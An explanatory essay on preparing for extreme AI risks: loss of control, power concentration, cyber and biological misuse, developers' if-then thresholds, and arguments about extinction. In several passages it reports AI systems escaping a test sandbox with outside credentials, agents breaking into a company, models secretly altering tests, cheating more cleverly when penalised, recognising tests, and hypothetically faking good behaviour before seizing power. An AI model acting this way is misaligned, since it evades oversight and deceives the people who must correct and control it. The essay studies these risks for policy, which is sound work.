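# Preparing for extreme AI risks before a capability threshold is crossed

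## What it means to prepare before a capability threshold

Preparing for an extreme AI risk means choosing, funding and rehearsing protective measures before AI systems can cause the harm. Some of these harms, such as computer break-ins, are familiar. Others, such as AI systems that nobody can switch off or a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove, exist so far only in arguments, laboratory tests and limited incidents. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about how much of this work to do in advance and which dangers warrant it.

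Suppose a government learns that an unreleased AI model has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is now running on rented cloud servers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to work out what a state would need to know: who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers would let it stop the model.

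None of this is easy to settle during an incident. The developer would probably notice first, if anyone did. Detection now relies on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The police could treat the event as a computer crime and the defence ministry could treat it as an attack, and each could reasonably wait for the other. The cloud provider is a private company, perhaps in another country, and may see no reason to cut off a customer who has paid. An agency needs legal authority to inspect the provider's records and order the servers shut down, and a legislature cannot pass such a law within hours. Delay is dangerous because containment may fail once a system has gained significant control over resources. Yet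 Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

A small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that even a competent government could improvise little of its response to an AI crisis. The team listed 65 capabilities a government might need and rated 13 of them against a library of scenarios. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation in advance. In some scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so a state that had most of them could still fail. The evidence is thin because the team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings per item, and it treats its results as tentative. But legal authority and working relationships take time to build, and that point hardly depends on the numbers.

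### Thresholds, lead time and uncertainty

"Capability threshold" has two meanings that are easily confused. The first is the level of ability at which a new kind of serious harm becomes possible, such as the point at which a model can copy itself to a rented server and keep running there. Whether a model has reached that level doesn't depend on any policy. The second is a level at which a developer or state has said it will act. A promise to take a set measure if AI reaches a set capability is called an if-then commitment, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains several. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company undertakes not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

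A developer may activate safeguards before it has proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or fail to activate them after the model has crossed it. OpenAI activated its High safeguards for biology with GPT-5 while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its own definition of the threshold. The second error is more worrying, and it can happen because tests missed the ability or because the developer had set the threshold somewhere else. Published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

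Lead time is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it work. If a measure takes two years to get working and the threshold is eighteen months away, a government that decides today will be six months late. It also won't know this, because nobody can predict with any confidence when the threshold will be crossed.

Much of the argument concerns speculative risks, meaning possible harms that people infer from reasoning or partial evidence, with no full instance yet observed. Such risks need not be fanciful; a full-scale nuclear war between superpowers is speculative in the same sense. But planners can't estimate them by counting how often they have happened, as an insurer does to price house fires. For many AI dangers, planners face deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes.

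Official planning deals poorly with risks whose timing and likelihood are hard to estimate. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those it judges less likely than one in 100,000 years, and officials cannot apply that probability cutoff without an estimate. The alternative is to look for robust measures, which help in many possible futures and do little harm in the rest.

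Planners also use extreme scenarios, which describe events leading to harm near the limit of what is thought possible. These scenarios are not meant as forecasts. The worst end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND, an American research institute, ran four times with participants playing the senior committee of the US National Security Council.

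### Prevention, detection, response and resilience

A notional equation in Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, helps to show where preparation can act:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

The signs mean that the factors interact, and the formula is not meant to be filled in with numbers. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The ability to cope covers what people can still do after an accident.

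Prevention keeps the harm from starting. In the case of the escaped model, it would mean securing the developer's computers so that the model could not copy itself out. Detection finds trouble while it is still small, for example by tracking who is using large amounts of computing power, or by watching for behaviour that tends to come before an escape. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators to watch for, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Response is what people do once the harm is under way, such as a named agency ordering the cloud provider to cut the servers off. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a harm, limit it and recover, whatever caused it. A hospital that can treat patients with its network down has some resilience, which would also help it after a flood.

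The four receive uneven attention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that the literature on losing control of AI deals almost exclusively with prevention and with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This emphasis is understandable because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, people who lose control of a strong AI system may be unable to cope, and then everything depends on prevention. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible", and concludes that the impossible ones call for immediate investment in resilience, to restrict what an AI system could attack. So even someone who doubts that control could be regained has reason to work on more than prevention, as long as that work is done before control is lost.

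### Two speculative dangers, and two with better evidence

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably stop them. Such systems are usually called "rogue AI". The evidence is partial but no longer only theoretical. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though people stopped the incident. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and in most of them a model could succeed only by getting out. Its Mythos 5 model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, against 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the version of November 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement,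 though it was measured in models that increasingly suspect they are being tested. A model that leaves a weak sandbox to finish its task is still far from one that people cannot stop, but experts dispute how far.

Power concentration occurs when a person, company or state uses AI to escape the checks that others place on it. A ruler who wants to ignore a court or cancel an election has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, that check would weaken. This could happen even if the AI worked perfectly and obeyed every order. The danger is also less obvious than an escaped model, since the actor may hold legitimate authority and may not intend the outcome. The Mengesha pilot included a power concentration scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most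 intellectual work), in which none of the 13 rated government capabilities was indispensable. The team interprets this to mean that either its list was incomplete or an emergency response cannot solve the problem.

The risks of cyber and biological misuse, in which people use AI to break into computers or make weapons, are less speculative because testers can measure the relevant abilities directly. OpenAI tested its models on flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, got the target to run code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). For biology and chemistry, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude 5.1 models defines two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone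 with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached CB-2. The most extreme case, an AI-assisted engineered pandemic, is also speculative.

States also have more to build on when preparing for biological and cyber risks. Mengesha and colleagues compared what their scenarios called for with what a government could improvise, and put the gap at 38% for biological scenarios and 36% for cyber scenarios, against 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration. They attribute the smaller gaps to existing institutions that can already do part of the work.

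### How the idea developed

The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Good wrote that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he offered no plan for a machine that wasn't.

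The demand for a plan came later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California that year. Number 21 of the 23, the Risks Principle, holds that AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". The last two principles address speculative dangers. Number 22 calls for strict control of self-improving systems, and number 23 for superintelligence that benefits all humanity "rather than one state or organization". *California ACR 96* (2023), a state legislative resolution that reprints the principles, counts 5,720 signatories, of whom 1,797 are AI and robotics researchers.

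*Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) reports interviews with six researchers and philosophers who agreed on the wording of the Risks Principle but disagreed considerably about how to apply it. Patrick Lin asked whether efforts should be "commensurate" with the probability of a risk, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together. Nate Soares thought that attention should follow its expected usefulness, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more effort than a larger one they can't. Dan Weld endorsed the principle but worried that talk of superhuman AI would distract from narrower systems that could do calamitous harm much sooner.

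The best-known statement of the concern is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It includes no proposals for how to do this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). No leader of Meta signed, and The Decoder remarked on the absence of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

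### Where AI stands in late 2026

The newest models have crossed some of the thresholds that developers set for themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High for cyber and biological risk, but below Critical for cyber and below High for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. In November it rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyber, and GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model it had released to the public at High for self-improvement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the new Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites that estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that the model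 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. Infobae reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Anthropic still rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But both companies report that their newest models show more signs of recognising a test, which makes all these figures a less certain guide to how the models behave outside tests.

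### Three positions and five questions

There are three broad positions on what to do. The first is to prepare early for many dangers at once, including those that nobody has observed. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* takes this position and calls society's response so far "incommensurate" with the rapid progress that many experts expect. The second puts human extinction at the centre of planning, on the ground that it is the one outcome from which nobody recovers. The third is to build general resilience now and take costlier, AI-specific measures as evidence comes in. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, supports the resilience half of this position, arguing that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

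People who accept the same facts about today's models still end up in different camps, mostly because they answer five questions differently:

- If capabilities rose very quickly, would there be time to react?
- How should unknown probabilities weigh against extreme stakes?
- Do warnings lead to action, including warning shots, the limited incidents that show a larger danger is real before the larger harm occurs?
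- Does guarding against rogue AI increase the danger of concentrated power?
- Does planning for extreme scenarios work?

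## The case for preparing early and for many dangers at once

The argument for starting early does not rest on a forecast of disaster. Its supporters mostly admit that they don't know how likely the worst outcomes are, and they need only a serious possibility of fast progress. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI capabilities may rise faster than people can build protections.
2. Some of the resulting harms are irreversible.
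3. Nobody can say which danger will come first.
4. Many protections cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.
5. So governments and developers should begin now, and should prepare for several dangers.

Preparation is urgent because AI is progressing fast, and it needs to cover more than one danger because we don't know which will come first. Irreversibility matters because societies usually make a technology safe by tightening the rules after accidents, which doesn't work if the first accident can't be undone. The argument about cost is meant for people who think the dangers are unlikely.

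The first three premises are empirical, though hard to test. Researchers can measure how fast models improve and how long a safety law takes to pass. They can also ask whether a given harm is reversible. Extinction plainly is not, but the answer is much less clear for a dictatorship that AI helps to sustain. Premise 4 is partly empirical and partly a value judgement. The cost of an inspectorate is a matter of fact, but comparing that cost with a harm to future generations requires a view on how much those people count. The step to the conclusion requires another value judgement, that it is better to waste money on a danger that never comes than to meet a real one unprepared. Most people make that judgement when they insure a house, though they would make it less readily if the premium were a third of their income.

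### Why its supporters won't wait

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors wrote in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, May 2024) that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They estimated neither, so this is a judgement made under uncertainty, but they gave reasons for it. Societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and there may be less time to prepare for AI. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, so anyone who relies on tests needs a wide safety margin. Some of the technical problems may also need breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule.

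They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, at a time when safety made up an estimated 1–3% of AI publications. They wanted external auditors to have access to the most advanced models, including their inner workings, from the start of development. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay within acceptable limits, as companies already do in aviation and medical devices. They also called on governments to build the capacity to license exceptionally capable systems, halt their development, and require security that could withstand a state's hackers.

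Many of these rules would do little until AI became more dangerous. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors want policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches a set capability and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive can still agree on such a rule, since sceptics expect it never to apply. If-then commitments by companies would fill the gap until regulation is ready. The research budget, however, would be spent whether or not the danger is real. Bengio and his co-authors would probably reply that safety research also helps with the harms of present systems.

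Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI system needs only a few abilities to do great harm. One that can break into computers or create a biological weapon is dangerous even if it can't do many ordinary tasks. AI also hasn't gained abilities in the order that people find easy. Models were writing code and designing drugs while they still struggled with simple physical tasks. A common reason for delay is that AI still can't do everything a person can, but a government that waits until it can may prepare too late.

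Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a report for the US Department of Defense on buying aircraft, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The figure applies only loosely to AI, because developers release new models every few months and a bad choice in one needn't last. The comparison fits laws, technical standards and company structures better, since they last longer.

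They go further than the five-step argument requires. They think developers should move slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example less than 0.001% per century. That is far more demanding than preparing early, and someone can accept all four premises without accepting it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) shares seven authors with the 2024 *Science* paper, including Bengio and Hinton. It narrows the earlier paper's concern about rapid progress in general to AI systems taking over AI research, which its authors believe could set off an intelligence explosion. Its recommendations no longer include a fixed share of research budgets, and they put more weight on finding out what is happening inside the companies. The new co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers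 the proposals would constrain.

Hendrycks has since written about conflict between states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Chan and colleagues cite it on the risk that rivals would threaten a state about to gain a decisive lead, or take pre-emptive action against it.

### Ten grand challenges

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a broader case, starting from a thought experiment in which all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 come within ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human thought, elections and treaty talks don't speed up along with technology, so leaders would have had much less time to think about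 these decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that AI is likely to bring about a decade like this, and premise 1 is much stronger if they are right.

They call the most important developments in such a decade "grand challenges". The definition starts from the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and works together for the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) by at least a thousandth of that difference. Nobody can measure anything in these units, but the definition shows that the category is much wider than existential catastrophe. For example, a technology that let a totalitarian regime keep 1% of all resources for ever could qualify, even if the rest of humanity flourished.

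The list has ten headings. For eight of them, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason not to leave the work to later AI systems.

| Grand challenge | Example | Reason to start now |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems fake good behaviour in training, then seize power | May arise before AI can help |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, or swarms of insect-sized drones | May arise before AI can help |
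| Power-concentrating mechanisms | An automated army obeys a single leader | May arise before AI can help, and the chance to act may pass |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | A regime staffs itself for ever with copies of one loyal AI system | The chance to act may pass |
| AI agents and digital minds | Societies must decide whether some AI systems have rights | The chance to act may pass |
| Space governance | One country or company takes most of the resources beyond Earth | The chance to act may pass |
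| New competitive pressures | The countries least careful about safety grow fastest | The chance to act may pass |
| Epistemic disruption | AI produces persuasive arguments for any falsehood | May arise before AI can help |
| Abundance | Enormous new wealth reaches only a few people | None given |
| Unknown unknowns | Technologies that nobody has imagined | None given |

Several of these have little to do with how anyone designs an AI system. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to the problems of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were not about steam engines. They also concede that technologies nobody has thought of might outnumber those on the list, which is the most uncomfortable form of premise 3.

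### Which problems can wait

An obvious objection is that alignment is the only thing worth working on now. On this view, most of the problems on the list would become urgent only once there is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If that AI is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. To decide which, they offer a test that comes down to three questions:

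- Will the problem arrive before AI can help with it?
- Will a chance to deal with it disappear before then?
- Could work done now change when superintelligent help arrives, what it is like, or who can use it?

If the answer is no each time, the problem can wait.

An opportunity to shape the rules can disappear because early rules set precedents. The last major agreement on outer space stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so whatever states agree next may still be in force during an intelligence explosion. Acting early also matters because institutions and treaties take years to negotiate and politicians hold office for years. And some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources in a world with superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything. They could in principle agree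 now to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign.

The search for new drugs is an example of work that can reasonably wait. If a government paid a thousand chemists to look for promising molecules by hand, they would do some good, but their work would hardly matter once AI could search much faster. The molecules will still be there to find later, and the chemists' results would make little difference to who can use the better tools.

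Regulators don't approve drugs faster just because software designs them faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key US meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Regulators may one day have to review a large number of AI-designed drugs at once, so they have reason to change their procedures beforehand.

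Work to prevent an AI-assisted seizure of power can't wait. The people who might attempt one often already have money, soldiers or public office, so AI of middling ability could be enough for them. They could succeed before superintelligence existed, and would then control the system that everyone else had hoped to ask for help. The chance to prevent this is also likely to shrink. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, but agreement will be harder to reach once particular people can see that they would be the ones in control. The protections also take time to build. A legislature would have to pass limits on automated forces, and someone would have to decide what an AI system should do when a president's order may conflict with the constitution.

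The test is in some tension with premise 3. To apply it, a planner has to guess whether a danger will arrive before the AI that could help with it, but part of the reason for preparing broadly was that nobody knows the order. The answers that depend on time lags still hold, because people know from experience how slowly treaties and laws move. It is much harder to predict whether AI will damage public reasoning before it can help protect it. So the case for starting now is stronger for slow institutional work than for problems that merely seem likely to come early.

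### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues apply the general argument to one possible event, an intelligence explosion that starts when AI systems do most AI research, and propose a programme of preparation. They regard the evidence for such an explosion as preliminary and sometimes mixed. But it could bring several dangers at once, including biological and cyber attacks, loss of control and power concentration, so preparing for it means preparing for a range of dangers.

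Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so research could become largely automatic without the public or the government knowing. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover this internal use inadequately or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest requiring standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how companies divide their spending between staff and computing power. Independent bodies could test systems before a company uses them internally. Auditors could also work inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Better figures would help both people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible and people who fear one.

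The second priority is to be able to steer and constrain the process. A government could limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or make further development conditional on adequate monitoring. It could work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular research workloads in an emergency. It could also require that some automated research take place on networks with no outside connection, so that a system could not escape. At the international level, Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify agreements on the pace of AI progress and running war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They warn that officials could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. The 2024 paper recommended powers to license and halt AI development but did not discuss that danger.

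Their third priority is to help society adapt. Governments should write emergency plans for several outcomes, including mass job losses and loss of control, and should adopt AI safely in their own work so that they can respond faster. They could publish the specifications for how government AI systems behave, and ensure that citizens and civil society have AI capable of detecting and contesting unlawful uses. They should also pay for better medical countermeasures, an area where AI may not help defenders as much as attackers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In cyber security, where attack and defence are both largely digital, defenders have a better chance of keeping up with attackers.

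Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare all this in advance and activate it as evidence comes in. Their view is closer than it might seem to that of people who would rather act on evidence. The two sides still disagree about how much should be ready before the evidence arrives.

### Choosing among many preparations

Nobody can prepare for everything. A legislature has time for only a few difficult laws each year, few people understand both AI and emergency planning, and an official who spends a month on asteroid mining can't spend that month on pathogens. A critic could say that a list of ten grand challenges, one of them labelled "unknown unknowns", fails to set priorities.

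MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that improve decisions in many areas at once, such as training civil servants to use AI, and robust measures against particular problems. They say much of this preparation has little downside if the intelligence explosion never happens. For example, an if-then commitment has the cost of designing and running the tests, but it needn't slow a developer down until a model reaches the trigger.

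The rule works well for emergency plans, reporting requirements and staff training. It also helps somewhat with unknown dangers, since a government that can take good advice quickly will be better placed whatever happens. Dormant powers are a harder case, because a law that lets officials pause work in a data centre imposes little burden while unused, but a bad government could abuse it.

Other proposals fail the rule. Spending a third of the research budget is a large cost whatever happens. Some measures reduce one danger but add to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of merging all advanced AI development into a single project, which would ease the race between companies but could concentrate power. They also suggest that developers might start an intelligence explosion earlier, so that it unfolds over a longer period and its fastest phase is easier to manage. This looks doubtful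 by the same standard, because an earlier start could be a serious mistake if nobody has solved alignment by then.

The rule also doesn't rank the measures that pass it. MacAskill doesn't seem to think this matters much. He has since put the risk of AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40% and, in a passage that *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes, called for an "everything and the kitchen sink" response, because many measures are easy wins and people should be pushing on most of them now. That is sound advice for a whole society, where different people can take up different tasks, but it is less useful to a minister with one bill to pass.

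The authors' reasons suggest a rough order for preparing. A government could start with measures that have long lead times and help against several dangers, such as legal authority to inspect AI companies and working relationships with cloud providers. It could design costlier measures now but activate them only when a trigger is met. Work that later AI could do better would come last.

The case for preparing early does not settle the decisions that would require the largest sacrifices, such as whether to slow AI development. A slowdown would delay medicines and other benefits whether or not the danger was real, so nobody can justify it by saying that preparation requires little sacrifice. Its supporters have to argue that the worst outcome is bad enough, and likely enough, to be worth the delay.

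## The case for planning around human extinction

Some people think extinction is both bad enough and likely enough to justify slowing AI development, or stopping parts of it. They would plan for that outcome first and give less weight to disasters from which people could recover. They offer at least five reasons, and often run them together:

1. Extinction is likely if AI development continues as it is.
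2. Extinction may be unlikely, but it is so much worse than any other disaster that it should still come first.
3. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so people have to prevent it at the first attempt.
4. The worst case tests a plan better than the average case does.
5. Talk of extinction gets attention.

One of these reasons can hold even if another fails. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand can't argue that it is likely, but can still argue from how bad it would be. Getting attention is a reason to talk about extinction rather than to plan around it.

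### The argument that extinction is likely

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill every human being.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the idea that AI is grown rather than built. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. A modern AI model comes out of training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Nobody knows what most of those numbers do, so a developer who dislikes how a model behaves can train it further but can't find the fault and correct it.

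They next claim that training a system towards a goal doesn't reliably give it that goal. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Soares gave an AI example in an interview with the magazine Persuasion. Users report that when they tell a model to solve a programming problem and stop altering the test that checks its answer, it admits the mistake, then alters the test again and hides what it did. Soares concludes that the model in some sense knows what its users want and does something else anyway.

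The last part of the argument is that a superintelligence with goals of its own would have reasons to get rid of people, even if it didn't hate them. People might switch it off or build a rival, and they use land and energy that it could use. It would win against them because it would be far better at science and strategy.

Few researchers would dispute the description of training, but most of the argument rests on a claim that is much harder to show, that the goals training produces would be lethal. A model that cheats on a programming test has shown that it can pursue the wrong thing, but not that it would do so even if people died as a result. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises the whole argument, from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The conclusion depends on every step, so near-certainty about it requires near-certainty about each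 one.

Paul Christiano made a more guarded case in his Hinton Lectures, given over three nights in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the training technique that made chatbots usable, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

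His argument relies more on recent evidence. Training rewards high scores, so it produces models that pursue them even by cheating or lying. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

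Christiano also thinks AI systems could soon be strong enough to succeed. He cited a Center for AI Safety test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The share of these jobs that AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

He declined to turn any of this into a calculated probability. There is no quantitative model of an AI takeover, he said, and no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events whose frequency could serve as a guide. "Any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion." He still gives numbers, but they describe different things:

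- In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20%, as reported in Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023).
- In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.
- In the November lectures he compared the risk to a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, which he hopes they won't.

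The first figure has no deadline and the last has a condition attached, so comparing them doesn't show how his view has changed. They are also estimates of takeover, which he thinks many people might survive. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made the stronger claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. In an AFP report carried by Gulf News, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific".

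Christiano would largely agree with Abbass about the percentages, and surveys of experts' guesses don't remove the problem. Setting the numbers aside, they still disagree about how dangerous the situation is. Abbass thinks it is controllable, though he wants governments to regulate. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* (2026).

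### Why the last one per cent matters

Other writers make a case that doesn't depend on extinction being likely. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

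With today's population of about 8 billion, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. If only deaths count, killing everyone would be about 1% worse. But the 80 million survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Parfit noted that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so killing everyone would also prevent almost all of the history that people might have had.

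Nick Bostrom used this comparison in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) to argue about how societies should set priorities. On a conservative estimate, he wrote, the Earth could support 10^16 future lives. Suppose that some measure reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. The expected gain is then:

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

By this calculation, a reduction in risk far too small for anyone to measure saves the equivalent of a hundred million lives. The result depends on counting possible future people as much as living ones. Someone who thinks a person loses nothing by never being born will see much less difference between Parfit's two wars. The calculation also multiplies a huge value by a tiny probability, a method many philosophers distrust.

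*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) offers a more modest version of the case that doesn't depend on future generations. Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100 launches. The *Challenger* disaster of 1986 killed seven people. Price suggests that AI that could end the species should be at least as safe as a commercial flight, which has a serious accident about once in 10 million trips.

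By that standard, a critic who is 99.9% sure that AI won't kill everyone is still accepting a risk 10,000 times too high. The comparison is crude, as Price admits, because airlines make millions of flights a year and humanity may develop superintelligence only once. But it shows why "probably not" is a weak reply. People can use Price's rule to decide when to take a danger seriously, but it gives little guidance on how much to sacrifice to avoid it.

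### No second attempt

After *Challenger*, NASA could redesign the seals that had failed and fly again. Extinction would leave nobody to do that.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. Developers can test a weak AI system as much as they like, but tests of a system that couldn't take over reveal little about what it would do if it could. Christiano shares the worry. In an interview quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong.

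An obvious reply is that people can learn from smaller failures, and some have already happened. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”* (2026), Christiano describes the harms of the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents as "very small-scale", though he fears irreversible ones from much more powerful systems. How useful the small failures are depends on whether powerful systems go wrong in the same ways as weak ones. If they do, developers can fix the problems early. But if a powerful system behaves well until it can win, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a run of small failures followed by successful fixes could mislead developers.

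People need evidence about the risk before they build a system that could escape control, because evidence that arrives afterwards may be useless. This argument does not imply that catastrophe is any more likely.

### Testing plans against the worst case

Climate researchers have had a similar dispute. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists had neglected the worst cases, but doesn't claim that warming will probably end civilisation. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave too little coverage to warming of 3 °C or more, relative to its likelihood. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

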